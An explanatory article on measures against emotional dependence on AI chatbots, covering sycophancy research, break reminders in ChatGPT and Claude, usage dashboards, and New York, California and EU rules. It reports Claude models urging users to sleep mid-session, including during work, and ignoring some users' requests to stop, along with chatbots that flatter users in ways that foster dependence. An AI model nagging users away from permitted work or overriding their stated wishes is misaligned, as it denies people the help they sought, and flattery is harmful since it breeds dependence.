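# Interventions against emotional dependence on AI companions and chatbots

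## What emotional dependence on a chatbot is and what can be done about it

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means relying on a conversational computer program for emotional needs such as comfort, reassurance or company, in a way that is hard to reduce and damages other parts of a person's life. The problem drew wide attention in the 2020s, once large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies) let people hold long, intimate conversations with software. Companies have added reminders and time limits and retrained their chatbots to reply differently, and some have removed features or whole models that users had grown close to. Governments have begun to require some of these measures by law.

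People form such bonds with two kinds of product. Companion apps are built mainly for an ongoing personal relationship with a simulated character. Well-known examples are Replika, with about 2.5 million users, and Character.AI, with about 28 million, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026). General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are all-purpose assistants that some people also use for company.

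General chatbots matter here because many people use them for companionship or emotional support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had turned to AI in the past year for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Of these, 68% had used a general chatbot and only 5% a product designed for companionship. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended. The bonds differ in strength, however. In surveys that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list.

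### How a chatbot fosters attachment

Emotional attachment to a chatbot is a felt bond that may or may not do harm. De Freitas takes four signs of attachment from psychological research that began with infants and their carers. People try to stay close to the attachment figure, suffer when it is gone, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it to get on with life. All four appear among users of companion apps, though the evidence for the last is limited.

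The simplest cause of emotional dependence is that a chatbot is always available, while a friend sleeps, works and has other troubles. Many chatbots also store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, which gives the user a history with the chatbot. A user who mentioned a job interview on Monday, for example, may get a question about it on Wednesday. A chatbot that also keeps a steady personality gives the user all three things named in the title of Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, and it can do this without having feelings.

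It is uncertain how much a chatbot's memory adds to users' feelings of closeness. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Closeness grew mainly through repeated contact rather than through the chatbot's access to personal information. However, five days create little shared history, so the result may not apply to a companion with a year of stored conversations.

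Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, people who receive sycophantic replies trust the chatbot more and are more willing to use it again. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

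None of this makes attachment harmful, but Kirk and colleagues identified one way it could become so. They adjusted models to behave more like a friend and had people talk with them for four weeks. Over that time, people found the chats less engaging but grew sadder at parting from the chatbot. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually rise and fall together, but dependence can follow when wanting persists after liking has faded.

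### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Heavy use means many sessions or long ones, and a person can use a chatbot heavily without being dependent on it. For example, a freelance translator might keep ChatGPT open for seven hours a day to check terminology and redraft awkward sentences, then go on holiday for a fortnight without it and not miss it.

Desmond, another invented example, is a widower who is attached to his Replika companion. He talks to it most evenings, is fond of it and would grieve if it disappeared. He still plays cards on Thursdays, and when his daughter visits he skips the conversation without hesitation.

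Ruth, a student, opens a general chatbot for fifteen minutes three or four nights a week, always after a quarrel with her boyfriend, and cannot settle until it assures her that she was right. She has stopped confiding in her friends, who have noticed and drifted away. She has twice tried to stop using the chatbot and lasted two days each time. Ruth is dependent on the chatbot even though she uses it for only about an hour a week. A cap of two hours a day would never affect her, though it would interrupt Ilse every working day.

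Loss of control and damage, the two features that set Ruth apart, come from older research on gambling, gaming and internet use. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) similarly define problematic use as use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. They followed 114 adults for a year and asked why some motives for using AI were associated with later problems. Using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties explained more of the link between motives and later problems than frequency of use did, even for people who had meant to use AI as a practical tool.

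How often people use chatbots is still relevant. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 young adults whether they felt dependent on chatbots. Those who did typically used one several times a day, and the others several times a week, but session length did not reliably differ between the groups. Few of those who felt dependent wanted company; most relied on chatbots for schoolwork, decisions and similar tasks. The finding therefore bears only indirectly on emotional dependence, but it suggests that interventions triggered only by long sessions may miss some dependent users.

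Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, distinguish how a person relies on a chatbot from what happens as a result, although the word "dependence" covers both. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, displaces other people or weakens a person's own judgment, and they record harm separately. Of 114 conversations from Replika and Character.AI, 63.2% contained at least one behavior related to overreliance, but only 10.5% contained visible harm. Some of the behaviors are mild, such as sharing one's private life, and transcripts don't show harm that a user never mentions to the chatbot. Even so, treating every sign of closeness as dependence would greatly overstate the number of dependent people.

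Other researchers make similar distinctions. The guidelines for classifying conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) count gratitude, reliance on AI for tasks and the disclosure of painful secrets as signs of attachment only if the user also shows an emotional need for the chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that some critics doubt "chatbot addiction" is a sound category because they see too little evidence that users' lives suffer. Questionnaires have not resolved the matter, since the young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent mostly disagreed with the statements that existing scales use to detect dependence. Estimates of how common the problem is depend on how it is defined. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) finds possible signs of heightened attachment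 in 0.15% of weekly users.

### The interventions in order of force

An intervention is more forceful when it makes it harder for a user to carry on as before. The order below is approximate, since having a chatbot urge its user in every reply to call a friend would be more intrusive than removing one feature.

| Intervention | What it acts on | Who imposes it | Can the user carry on as before? |
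|---|---|---|---|
| Usage dashboard or self-set limit | Time | The user, with the company's tools | Yes |
| Break prompt | Time | Company or state | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Non-human notice | Belief | Company or state | Yes |
| Redirection | Advice | Company, sometimes under state rules | Yes, but the replies differ |
| Narrowed features or personality | The relationship | Company, sometimes under state pressure | Only with an altered chatbot |
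| Hard limit | Time or, in a ban, the relationship | Company or state | No |
| Withdrawal | The relationship | Usually the company | No |

A usage dashboard shows people their own habits and lets them decide whether to change them. Anthropic's *Reflect with Claude* describes a dashboard that covers up to twelve months of activity and lets users schedule break reminders or set quiet hours. Anthropic explains that a user who opens Claude during quiet hours can still choose "Continue". Such tools suit someone who already wants to cut down and needs only a timely reminder. They do nothing for a person who never opens the settings. Teenagers are a partial exception because their parents may control some of the settings, as Priyadarshini (2026) reports for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*.

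A break prompt is a message suggesting that the user pause or stop for now, but the user can ignore it. The company chooses when it appears, so it reaches people who never asked for it. OpenAI shows these reminders in ChatGPT during long sessions. Ilse would see one at her desk, but Ruth's quarter of an hour would be too short to trigger one.

Non-human notices, which remind the user that the chatbot is software, can correct the false belief that it is a person, which some users may hold. But users can become attached without believing this. Namvarpour and colleagues studied forum posts, most of them apparently by teenagers, in which users who knew the companion was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief.

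Redirection takes place within the conversation, when the chatbot encourages the user to contact friends, family or professionals. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people, ChatGPT is friendly, presents itself as an addition to human company and asks what makes the conversations feel easier. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar approach for users who defer to a chatbot on emotional questions, in which the chatbot asks for the user's own judgment before it offers a recommendation. Because redirection is not labelled, a user may take it for the companion's own opinion, or for a rebuff, without knowing that the company trained the chatbot to answer that way.

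A company can also limit what the chatbot does or change how it behaves. It may remove a feature, as Replika did with erotic role-play, make the chatbot's personality less warm, or pass certain conversations to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced such a switch for some sensitive conversations, including those with signs of acute distress, regardless of which model the user had selected. Such changes can amount to companion disruption, meaning a change by the provider that alters or ends an ongoing relationship with a chatbot. Users may feel that they are talking to someone else, even though they can still log in.

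Hard limits are caps or bans that the user cannot dismiss. A daily cap restricts how much a user can chat each day but lets the relationship continue. A ban on open-ended chat, which Character.AI has applied to minors, ends the relationship for everyone in the banned group, including users who were not dependent.

Withdrawal, the bluntest measure, removes the model or app altogether. Companies often do this for commercial or technical reasons rather than in response to dependence, but the effect on an attached user may be the same. Nguyen and colleagues note that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described the loss of a relationship, and some reported anxiety and trouble sleeping.

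The same researchers argue that the more intrusive a measure is, the more evidence a company should have before using it, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. Desmond can dismiss a needless break prompt with a click, but a needless ban would take away his evenings with the companion and perhaps the comfort that made the week bearable.

People disagree about whether the stronger measures are worth that risk. Defenders point out that a dependent person, by definition, has trouble stopping alone, and that what people want when they open an app may not be what they want on reflection. Knox and colleagues compare this to giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit. Opponents reply that interventions can hurt the people they are meant to help. In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one user whose chatbot had encouraged her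 to see a therapist answered that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Interventions can also fail if users click past the message or move to another app. And some adults have thought the matter over and prefer the chatbot's company, perhaps because they have little other company to choose from. Overruling them is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. Philosophers distinguish several kinds, some harder to defend than others. Quiet hours that Ruth sets for herself are not paternalistic, because she has agreed to them, but they would be if a company imposed them on her for her own good and gave her no way past them.

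## Break prompts in ChatGPT and Claude

Ruth decides when her own quiet hours apply, whereas OpenAI decides when ChatGPT's break reminder appears. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that users would start to see "gentle reminders during long sessions to encourage breaks". In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude began urging people to rest, apparently by accident. That July, Anthropic added reminders that users schedule themselves.

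### ChatGPT's pop-up

The reminder is a small box headed "Just checking in". It contains a note that the user has been chatting a while, followed by the question "is this a good time for a break?" Below are two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither label mentions stopping, so a user who wants a break presumably presses the second button or closes the app.

OpenAI does not say how many minutes count as a long session, or whether briefly closing the app restarts the count. It also said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. Outsiders therefore can't work out who sees them.

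OpenAI said the pop-up was meant to keep users in control of their time. The same post announced that ChatGPT would help people think through personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, without giving them an answer. It dealt with dependence under a separate heading, where OpenAI described work on detecting distress after its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependence. Later in 2025, however, OpenAI listed the reminders with crisis hotlines and the rerouting of sensitive conversations among its changes for people in distress.

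OpenAI wrote in the August post that it cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But Ruth returns because she cannot settle without the chatbot, and return rates don't distinguish her from a satisfied customer. The pop-up doesn't address this kind of dependence, since someone can take every suggested break and still come back the next day.

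OpenAI's later announced changes concern teenagers. In July 2026, OpenAI made the reminders more frequent for teenagers who spend extended time in ChatGPT. A month later, it introduced a separate version of the product, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI places users in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teenagers' break reminders also include a non-human notice, which tells them that they are talking to AI.

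OpenAI promises to measure teenagers' use and publish what it learns. So far it has given no results for the break reminders, either in the 2025 announcement or in the one for teenagers a year later. Nobody outside the company knows how many people stop when they see a reminder, or for how long.

### Claude's advice to go to bed

In spring 2026, Claude would tell users to get some rest in the middle of a conversation, often a long one. These break prompts were unannounced. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) dates the behavior to March at the latest and reports it in several models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of people on Reddit describing the same thing. Some got a plain "get some rest", while one user got "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight".

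Many of the complaints were about timing. One user reported that Claude often suggested stopping at about half past eight in the morning and proposed carrying on "in the morning". Another objected to "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a work tool after Claude urged them to leave a late-night coding session because the work would go better after sleep. Other users found the reminders thoughtful. Forum posts can't show which reaction was more common, because people who are mildly pleased by a remark rarely post about it.

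The remarks were also hard to switch off. Some users told Claude to stop or wrote a standing instruction in its settings, but PCWorld reports that this worked only for some. By contrast, users can close ChatGPT's pop-up with a click.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was trying to save computing power. They had some reason to, since demand for Claude had caused several service outages that year, according to DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026). A subscriber who pays a flat fee also costs the company less by logging off early. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks the theory unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person has been using it and because Anthropic had just arranged for a large amount of extra computing capacity. The second reason is weaker, since a company can be short of capacity while it waits for more. A better one is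 that Anthropic already limits use openly through its subscription plans, so it had little need for a hint that users could ignore.

Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, wrote on X that the behavior was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. McAllister did not explain the cause, and outside experts could only guess. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the model was repeating phrases from its training text, which contains a great deal about people needing sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suspected either hidden instructions from Anthropic or a nearly full context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once). As the window fills, the model may turn to phrases that end a conversation, such as "good night".

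The context-window explanation would account for the odd hours, because a conversation can grow long at any time of day. It is still a guess, and Derikiants said only further research by Anthropic could settle it.

If McAllister is right, the remarks were a fault and not a policy, so they aren't evidence of what Anthropic thinks users need. They do show how people react when the chatbot itself suggests a break. Some users found the remarks kind, a reaction that a pop-up with two buttons is unlikely to produce. Others found them nagging, especially when Claude suggested sleep at the wrong time of day, which could also make users trust its advice less.

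### Reflect and limits that users set themselves

Anthropic released Reflect, a usage dashboard in Claude's settings, on 9 July 2026. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a summary of each user's main topics, busiest hours and kinds of task. The dashboard also occasionally shows a question, such as what users would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude were faster. Users can then discuss their answers with Claude, which adds to the usage that some of them may be trying to reduce.

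The dashboard also leads to two controls, break reminders and quiet hours. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that the break reminder counts a user's total daily time with Claude across the website, desktop program and phone app. When the total reaches the chosen amount, the user can stop, postpone the reminder or dismiss it. According to Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, users can set the reminder for anywhere from 15 minutes to a few hours and choose different quiet hours for each day of the week. Anthropic stresses that neither control locks users out.

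Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the company wanted to improve how people use Claude without encouraging them to spend more time with it. At launch, the dashboard did not show time spent. Linthicum explained that Anthropic had no internal system for measuring it when work on the dashboard began. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* reports that Linthicum also called time spent a number the product team "didn't want to maximise".

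Critics see the dashboard as a sales tool. According to The Next Web, the technology site TechCrunch argues that a list of everything Claude has done for someone makes it feel indispensable, and that the dashboard's tips, such as moving recurring work into a saved project, make it harder to switch to a competitor. This criticism is fair for the summaries and tips but much weaker for quiet hours, which don't promote Claude and can only reduce use.

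Such controls suit users who, like Ruth, already want to cut down. Quiet hours from nine until midnight would reach her at the right moment because they depend on the time of day, regardless of how long her visit is.

### Why session length is a poor trigger

The survey by Milton and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that session length identifies the users who need a break, as a company assumes when it prompts users only in long sessions. The 74 young adults who felt dependent on chatbots differed from the other 216 in how often they used them, but not reliably in how long each session lasted. The dependent group also reported more growth in their use, typically saying it had "increased a lot", while the others typically said it had "increased a little".

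This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers counted a difference between the groups only if it was fairly large and survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed a modest difference in session length. Participants estimated their own habits, and only five of those who felt dependent used chatbots for companionship. Milton and colleagues warn against changing policy immediately based on their results, though some American states already require a notice after three hours of use, and China's 2026 rules require one after two.

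An experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), which Milton and colleagues cite, seems to point the other way. In it, longer use of a chatbot predicted more loneliness and more emotional dependence. The two findings could both be true, because many short sessions can easily add up to more total time than a few long ones.

A break prompt triggered by long, uninterrupted use can reach people who don't need it and miss people who talk to a companion often but briefly. OpenAI's threshold is not public, but a hypothetical company might show its prompt after one hour without a pause. Tomas, an invented user, is a programmer who spends three hours in one sitting with a chatbot, looking for a fault in a payment system. The prompt interrupts his work, though he has no use for it; once he finds the fault, he stops and goes swimming. Leila, another invented user, talks to her companion 25 times in one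 day, including at work and during dinner with a friend. She never sees the prompt because each conversation lasts only six minutes, although they add up to two and a half hours.

The outcome also depends on how long a gap the company counts as a pause, a setting users never see. If Leila's 25 talks are spread evenly over sixteen waking hours, the gaps between them last about 32 minutes. A company that ends a session after 30 idle minutes will record 25 short sessions. One that waits an hour will record a single session of more than fifteen hours and may show her a prompt as soon as she opens her third talk.

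Other triggers work better in some cases and worse in others. The table compares three, using invented thresholds. It also adds Ruth and an office worker who asks a chatbot 25 one-minute questions about spreadsheets.

| Trigger | Tomas: one 3-hour session | Leila: 25 talks of 6 minutes | Ruth: 15 minutes after a quarrel | Office worker: 25 one-minute questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour without a pause | Prompt | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
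| Two hours in total in a day | Prompt | Prompt, after the 20th talk | No prompt | No prompt |
| More than ten chats in a day | No prompt | Prompt | No prompt | Prompt |

Claude's break reminder uses a daily total, so it would interrupt both Leila and Tomas if each had set it to two hours. Counting chats would distinguish Leila from Tomas, but it would also interrupt the office worker, whose questions are harmless. None of the three triggers would interrupt Ruth, because a timer doesn't measure her loss of control or the damage to her friendships.

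A company would have to analyze what Ruth writes to identify her, and it would sometimes misjudge her. The best argument for timers, though they are crude, is that a company can count minutes without reading anyone's conversations. But it would learn more about Leila from her total daily time and number of visits than from the length of her longest chat.

### Reminders and limits on phones and TikTok

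The strongest evidence on self-set limits comes from social media. In 2020 three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reported the results, and *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper, discussed them again.

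A randomly chosen group could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily limit for each app. The limit took effect the next day, so participants chose it before they were tempted to keep using the app. When they reached the limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Some could override this at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend the limit at all. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% did it. Over twelve weeks, the group used the apps for 22 minutes a day (about 16%) less than the control group. The effect did not fade, and participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

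Another part of the experiment tested whether cutting use temporarily has a lasting effect. For three weeks the economists paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so using less for a while evidently made it easier to keep using less. Using an economic model that combined both parts of the experiment, the economists estimated that people would spend 31% less time on these apps if they had no self-control problems. The effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

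Well-being improved less than time use did. People with limits reported fewer habits associated with addiction, such as losing sleep or staying on longer than they meant to. Their overall well-being rose so little that chance could explain it, and neither the limits nor the payments had a significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

A reminder that TikTok set by default for teenagers, at 60 minutes of use a day, had a far smaller effect. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), citing a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, reports that teenagers' average use in the company's tests fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. TikTok also shows videos that suggest a break, which one executive described internally as a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

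TikTok may not have wanted a larger effect. According to the complaint, its first measure of success was public trust gained through media coverage, and time spent was not among its measures. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* also reports an allegation that the company planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or roughly eleven minutes a day. TikTok responded that the complaint takes misleading quotes and outdated documents out of context. The public has seen mostly the state's summaries of the internal research, so outsiders can't check how TikTok ran the test. Still, TikTok had little reason to understate the effect, since it had an interest in showing that its safety features work.

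### How far the results carry over to chatbots

The two tests differ too much for the gap between 16% and 1.4% to show that people obey their own limits and ignore a company's. One test involved adults with an average age of 34, and the other involved teenagers. The surveys also walked the adults through choosing limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. They point out that most phones and large platforms already have such limits but people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in menus.

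Claude's reminders are in a settings menu too, and they lack the delay that many of the phone users faced. The economists reason that a craving often passes within minutes, so a short wait lets people decide more calmly, while a limit they can lift at once may hardly restrain them. If nobody can lift the limit, people may regret setting it and stop using the tool altogether. Anthropic chose the gentle end of that range. Quiet hours with an optional five-minute wait would be stricter and would still leave the choice to the user.

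ChatGPT's pop-up resembles TikTok's reminder more closely, because it comes from the company and appears whether or not the person wants to cut down. That similarity is only a weak reason to expect a small effect. Unlike a feed of short videos, a conversation pauses after every reply, and a suggestion to stop may work better at a pause. But a person in distress may want the chatbot more urgently than a bored teenager wants another video. Ruth's need for reassurance lasts until the quarrel is over, so it might outlast even a twenty-minute delay.

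Time spent is also a poor measure of success for someone like her. She uses her chatbot for a little under an hour a week, so a 16% cut would save her about eight minutes. If she still consulted it after every quarrel and avoided her friends, she would be as dependent as before.

Direct evidence would be more informative than these comparisons. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their reminders without reporting a trial of them, and Milton and colleagues asked people about their habits without testing a prompt. There may be unpublished tests, as there were at TikTok. OpenAI could run a good test by hiding the pop-up from a random share of its users for a few months. It would need to compare the two groups' total time and number of visits over whole weeks, and ask some users in each group about other chatbots, their friendships and whether they had tried to cut down. Shorter sessions alone would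 be weak evidence of a benefit, because users who take a break can start a new chat a few minutes later.

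## Laws that require reminders: New York, California and the proposed EU rules

OpenAI and Anthropic added their reminders voluntarily and can drop them at any time. New York and California require reminders in companion products by law. New York requires companies to notify all users that they are not talking to a human. California also requires a prompt to take a break, but guarantees repeated reminders only to minors. The European Union has no comparable law yet, but in September 2026 the European Commission proposed rules that would change how companies design chatbots for minors.

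### What New York and California require

New York enacted its law in May 2025, and the duty to notify users began on 5 November that year, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and sustaining a dialogue about the user's personal life. The law exempts customer-service bots, workplace tools and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT might qualify for the last exemption, even when someone uses it for comfort.

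New York requires companies to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours as it continues, though the opening notice is needed only once a day. If Desmond lived in New York, he would see the notice every evening he talked to his Replika companion, or a few hundred times a year.

The law does not define a continuing interaction. Leila, who talks to her companion 25 times a day for six minutes each time, would see one notice a day if each talk counted separately, and six if her whole sixteen-hour day counted as one interaction.

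California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it is now in force. The law covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, and the exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots with no other use. SB 243 therefore probably applies to general chatbots more easily than New York's law does.

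| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a notice | Every user | Any user, if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human; every user the company knows is a minor |
| When | At the start, up to once a day, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours for known minors; no interval for adults |
| What it must say | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human; for minors, the repeated notice also suggests a break |
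| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | Anyone whom a violation injures |
| What a violation can cost | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

In California, an adult who knows that a companion is software may never see a notice. However, SB 243 does not explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test. The law firm Skadden suggests in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that, because users can sue, companies may want to show the notice even where they believe many users don't need it.

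According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, users in New York cannot sue under the law, and fines go to a suicide prevention fund. Californians can sue, but they must show that the violation injured them. For example, a company might show a 15-year-old none of the three reminders due during a ten-hour session. If the teenager proved an injury and a court counted each missed reminder as a violation, the company would owe at least $3,000. Proving an injury may be difficult, though, because users can ignore the reminders.

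An earlier version of SB 243 was stricter. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, it required notices every three hours for all users. It also required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from giving users unpredictable rewards, which make slot machines hard to leave, or encouraging them to use the companion more. Technology trade groups opposed that version. The final law omits the requirement on rewards and engagement, as well as the regular notices for adults.

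California will also learn little about whether its reminders work. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for suicidal users. The law limits the reports to those subjects, so they won't show how many teenagers took a break after a reminder.

### Twelve state laws

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are communicating with AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help.

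The states differ on how often a chatbot must disclose that it is not human. Some require the disclosure only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices in long conversations, and several have stricter rules for minors. Washington also requires companies to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Such a rule makes the notice more useful, because the chatbot could otherwise contradict it later.

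Most of the laws protect only minors from dependence. Ten of the twelve, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, impose extra duties when the user is a minor. According to Tobey and colleagues, these duties generally include reasonable measures against points or rewards that drive engagement, and against emotional manipulation such as discouraging a young person from seeking help from adults. California's SB 243 is an exception, since its final form mentions neither. Connecticut goes furthest by forbidding a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

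A bill that advanced to a third reading in the New York State Senate would prohibit AI companion features that lawmakers consider unsafe for minors.

These laws mainly give adults disclosures and crisis referrals. If a chatbot told an adult user that her friends were not worth calling, most of the laws would not protect her from that advice, though she might see a notice that it came from software.

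### The case against non-human notices

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know a companion is AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human". According to Bores, the state's reminder is meant to interrupt that process before an emotional attachment develops.

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticized such rules in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. Their objection concerns people who knowingly turn to a chatbot for company, according to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

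They argue first that users already know chatbots aren't human. Several studies, including Namvarpour and colleagues' study of forum posts, have found that people in relationships with chatbots know this and become strongly attached anyway.

Knowing that a chatbot isn't human may even strengthen a user's attachment to it. According to Campos-Castillo, people are more likely to confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human, and they expect that it won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. Campos-Castillo also told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that decades of research show that sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment. The two researchers infer that a reminder could therefore lead to more confiding and a closer attachment. This inference is weaker than the evidence behind it, since a user who already confides in a companion because it is software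 may not confide more after a reminder.

The researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Recent research describes a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it isn't human. The researchers infer that a reminder could draw attention to this sadness and make an isolated person feel more alone. They fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this reality could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join it. They point to a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message shows that someone can have this wish, but it doesn't show that a reminder can provoke it.

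A reminder can hurt even if it tells people nothing new, because a person can know something without having it in mind. Desmond knows that his wife is dead, yet a letter addressed to her can still spoil his morning. A notice could affect him in a similar way if it appeared while he was telling his companion about her.

The same distinction supports Bores's case for the notice, which does not depend on users being mistaken. If users know the chatbot isn't human but lose sight of this during a conversation, an interruption could weaken their attachment without telling them anything new. The disagreement is therefore about the effect of reminding users, which might loosen the bond, sadden them or do both. Studies showing that users already know the chatbot isn't human don't establish which of these happens.

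Experiments could test whether reminders prevent attachment. Campos-Castillo told Higley that there was no clear evidence that they do, and both researchers want studies of when and how to deliver reminders. An experiment would need to measure users' loneliness and contact with other people as well as their attachment, because a notice that made someone use a companion less could still leave that person worse off. The nine laws due to take effect in 2027 could also let researchers compare states with and without repeated notices, unless companies show the same messages everywhere.

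Companies can reduce the risk of harm from reminders through timing and wording. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations. New York requires a notice at least every three hours, so a company may send one early. For example, it could send the notice after two and a half hours, while the user is chatting about a television series. That is probably better than waiting until the third hour, when the user may be describing a funeral. But the company would have to analyze the conversation to choose the moment, and it could not postpone a notice past the third hour, even if the moment was bad for the user.

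New York's law gives companies more freedom over wording. It requires only a clear statement that the user is not communicating with a human, and a company can add something kinder. Campos-Castillo told Higley that the notice must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted law does not require that phrase, which could be especially painful for an attached user.

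The objection applies most strongly to New York's daily notice when it is shown to adults who already know they are talking to a chatbot. California's notice for adults is easier to defend because it is required only when users are likely to mistake the chatbot for a person. California's reminders for minors are more like New York's, since they appear every three hours whether or not the minor is confused.

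### The EU proposal to regulate design

In May 2026, the EU still had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative practices, but lawmakers did not write it with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 to fill this gap for minors. Public feedback closed on 26 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, still have to debate the proposal before it can become law.

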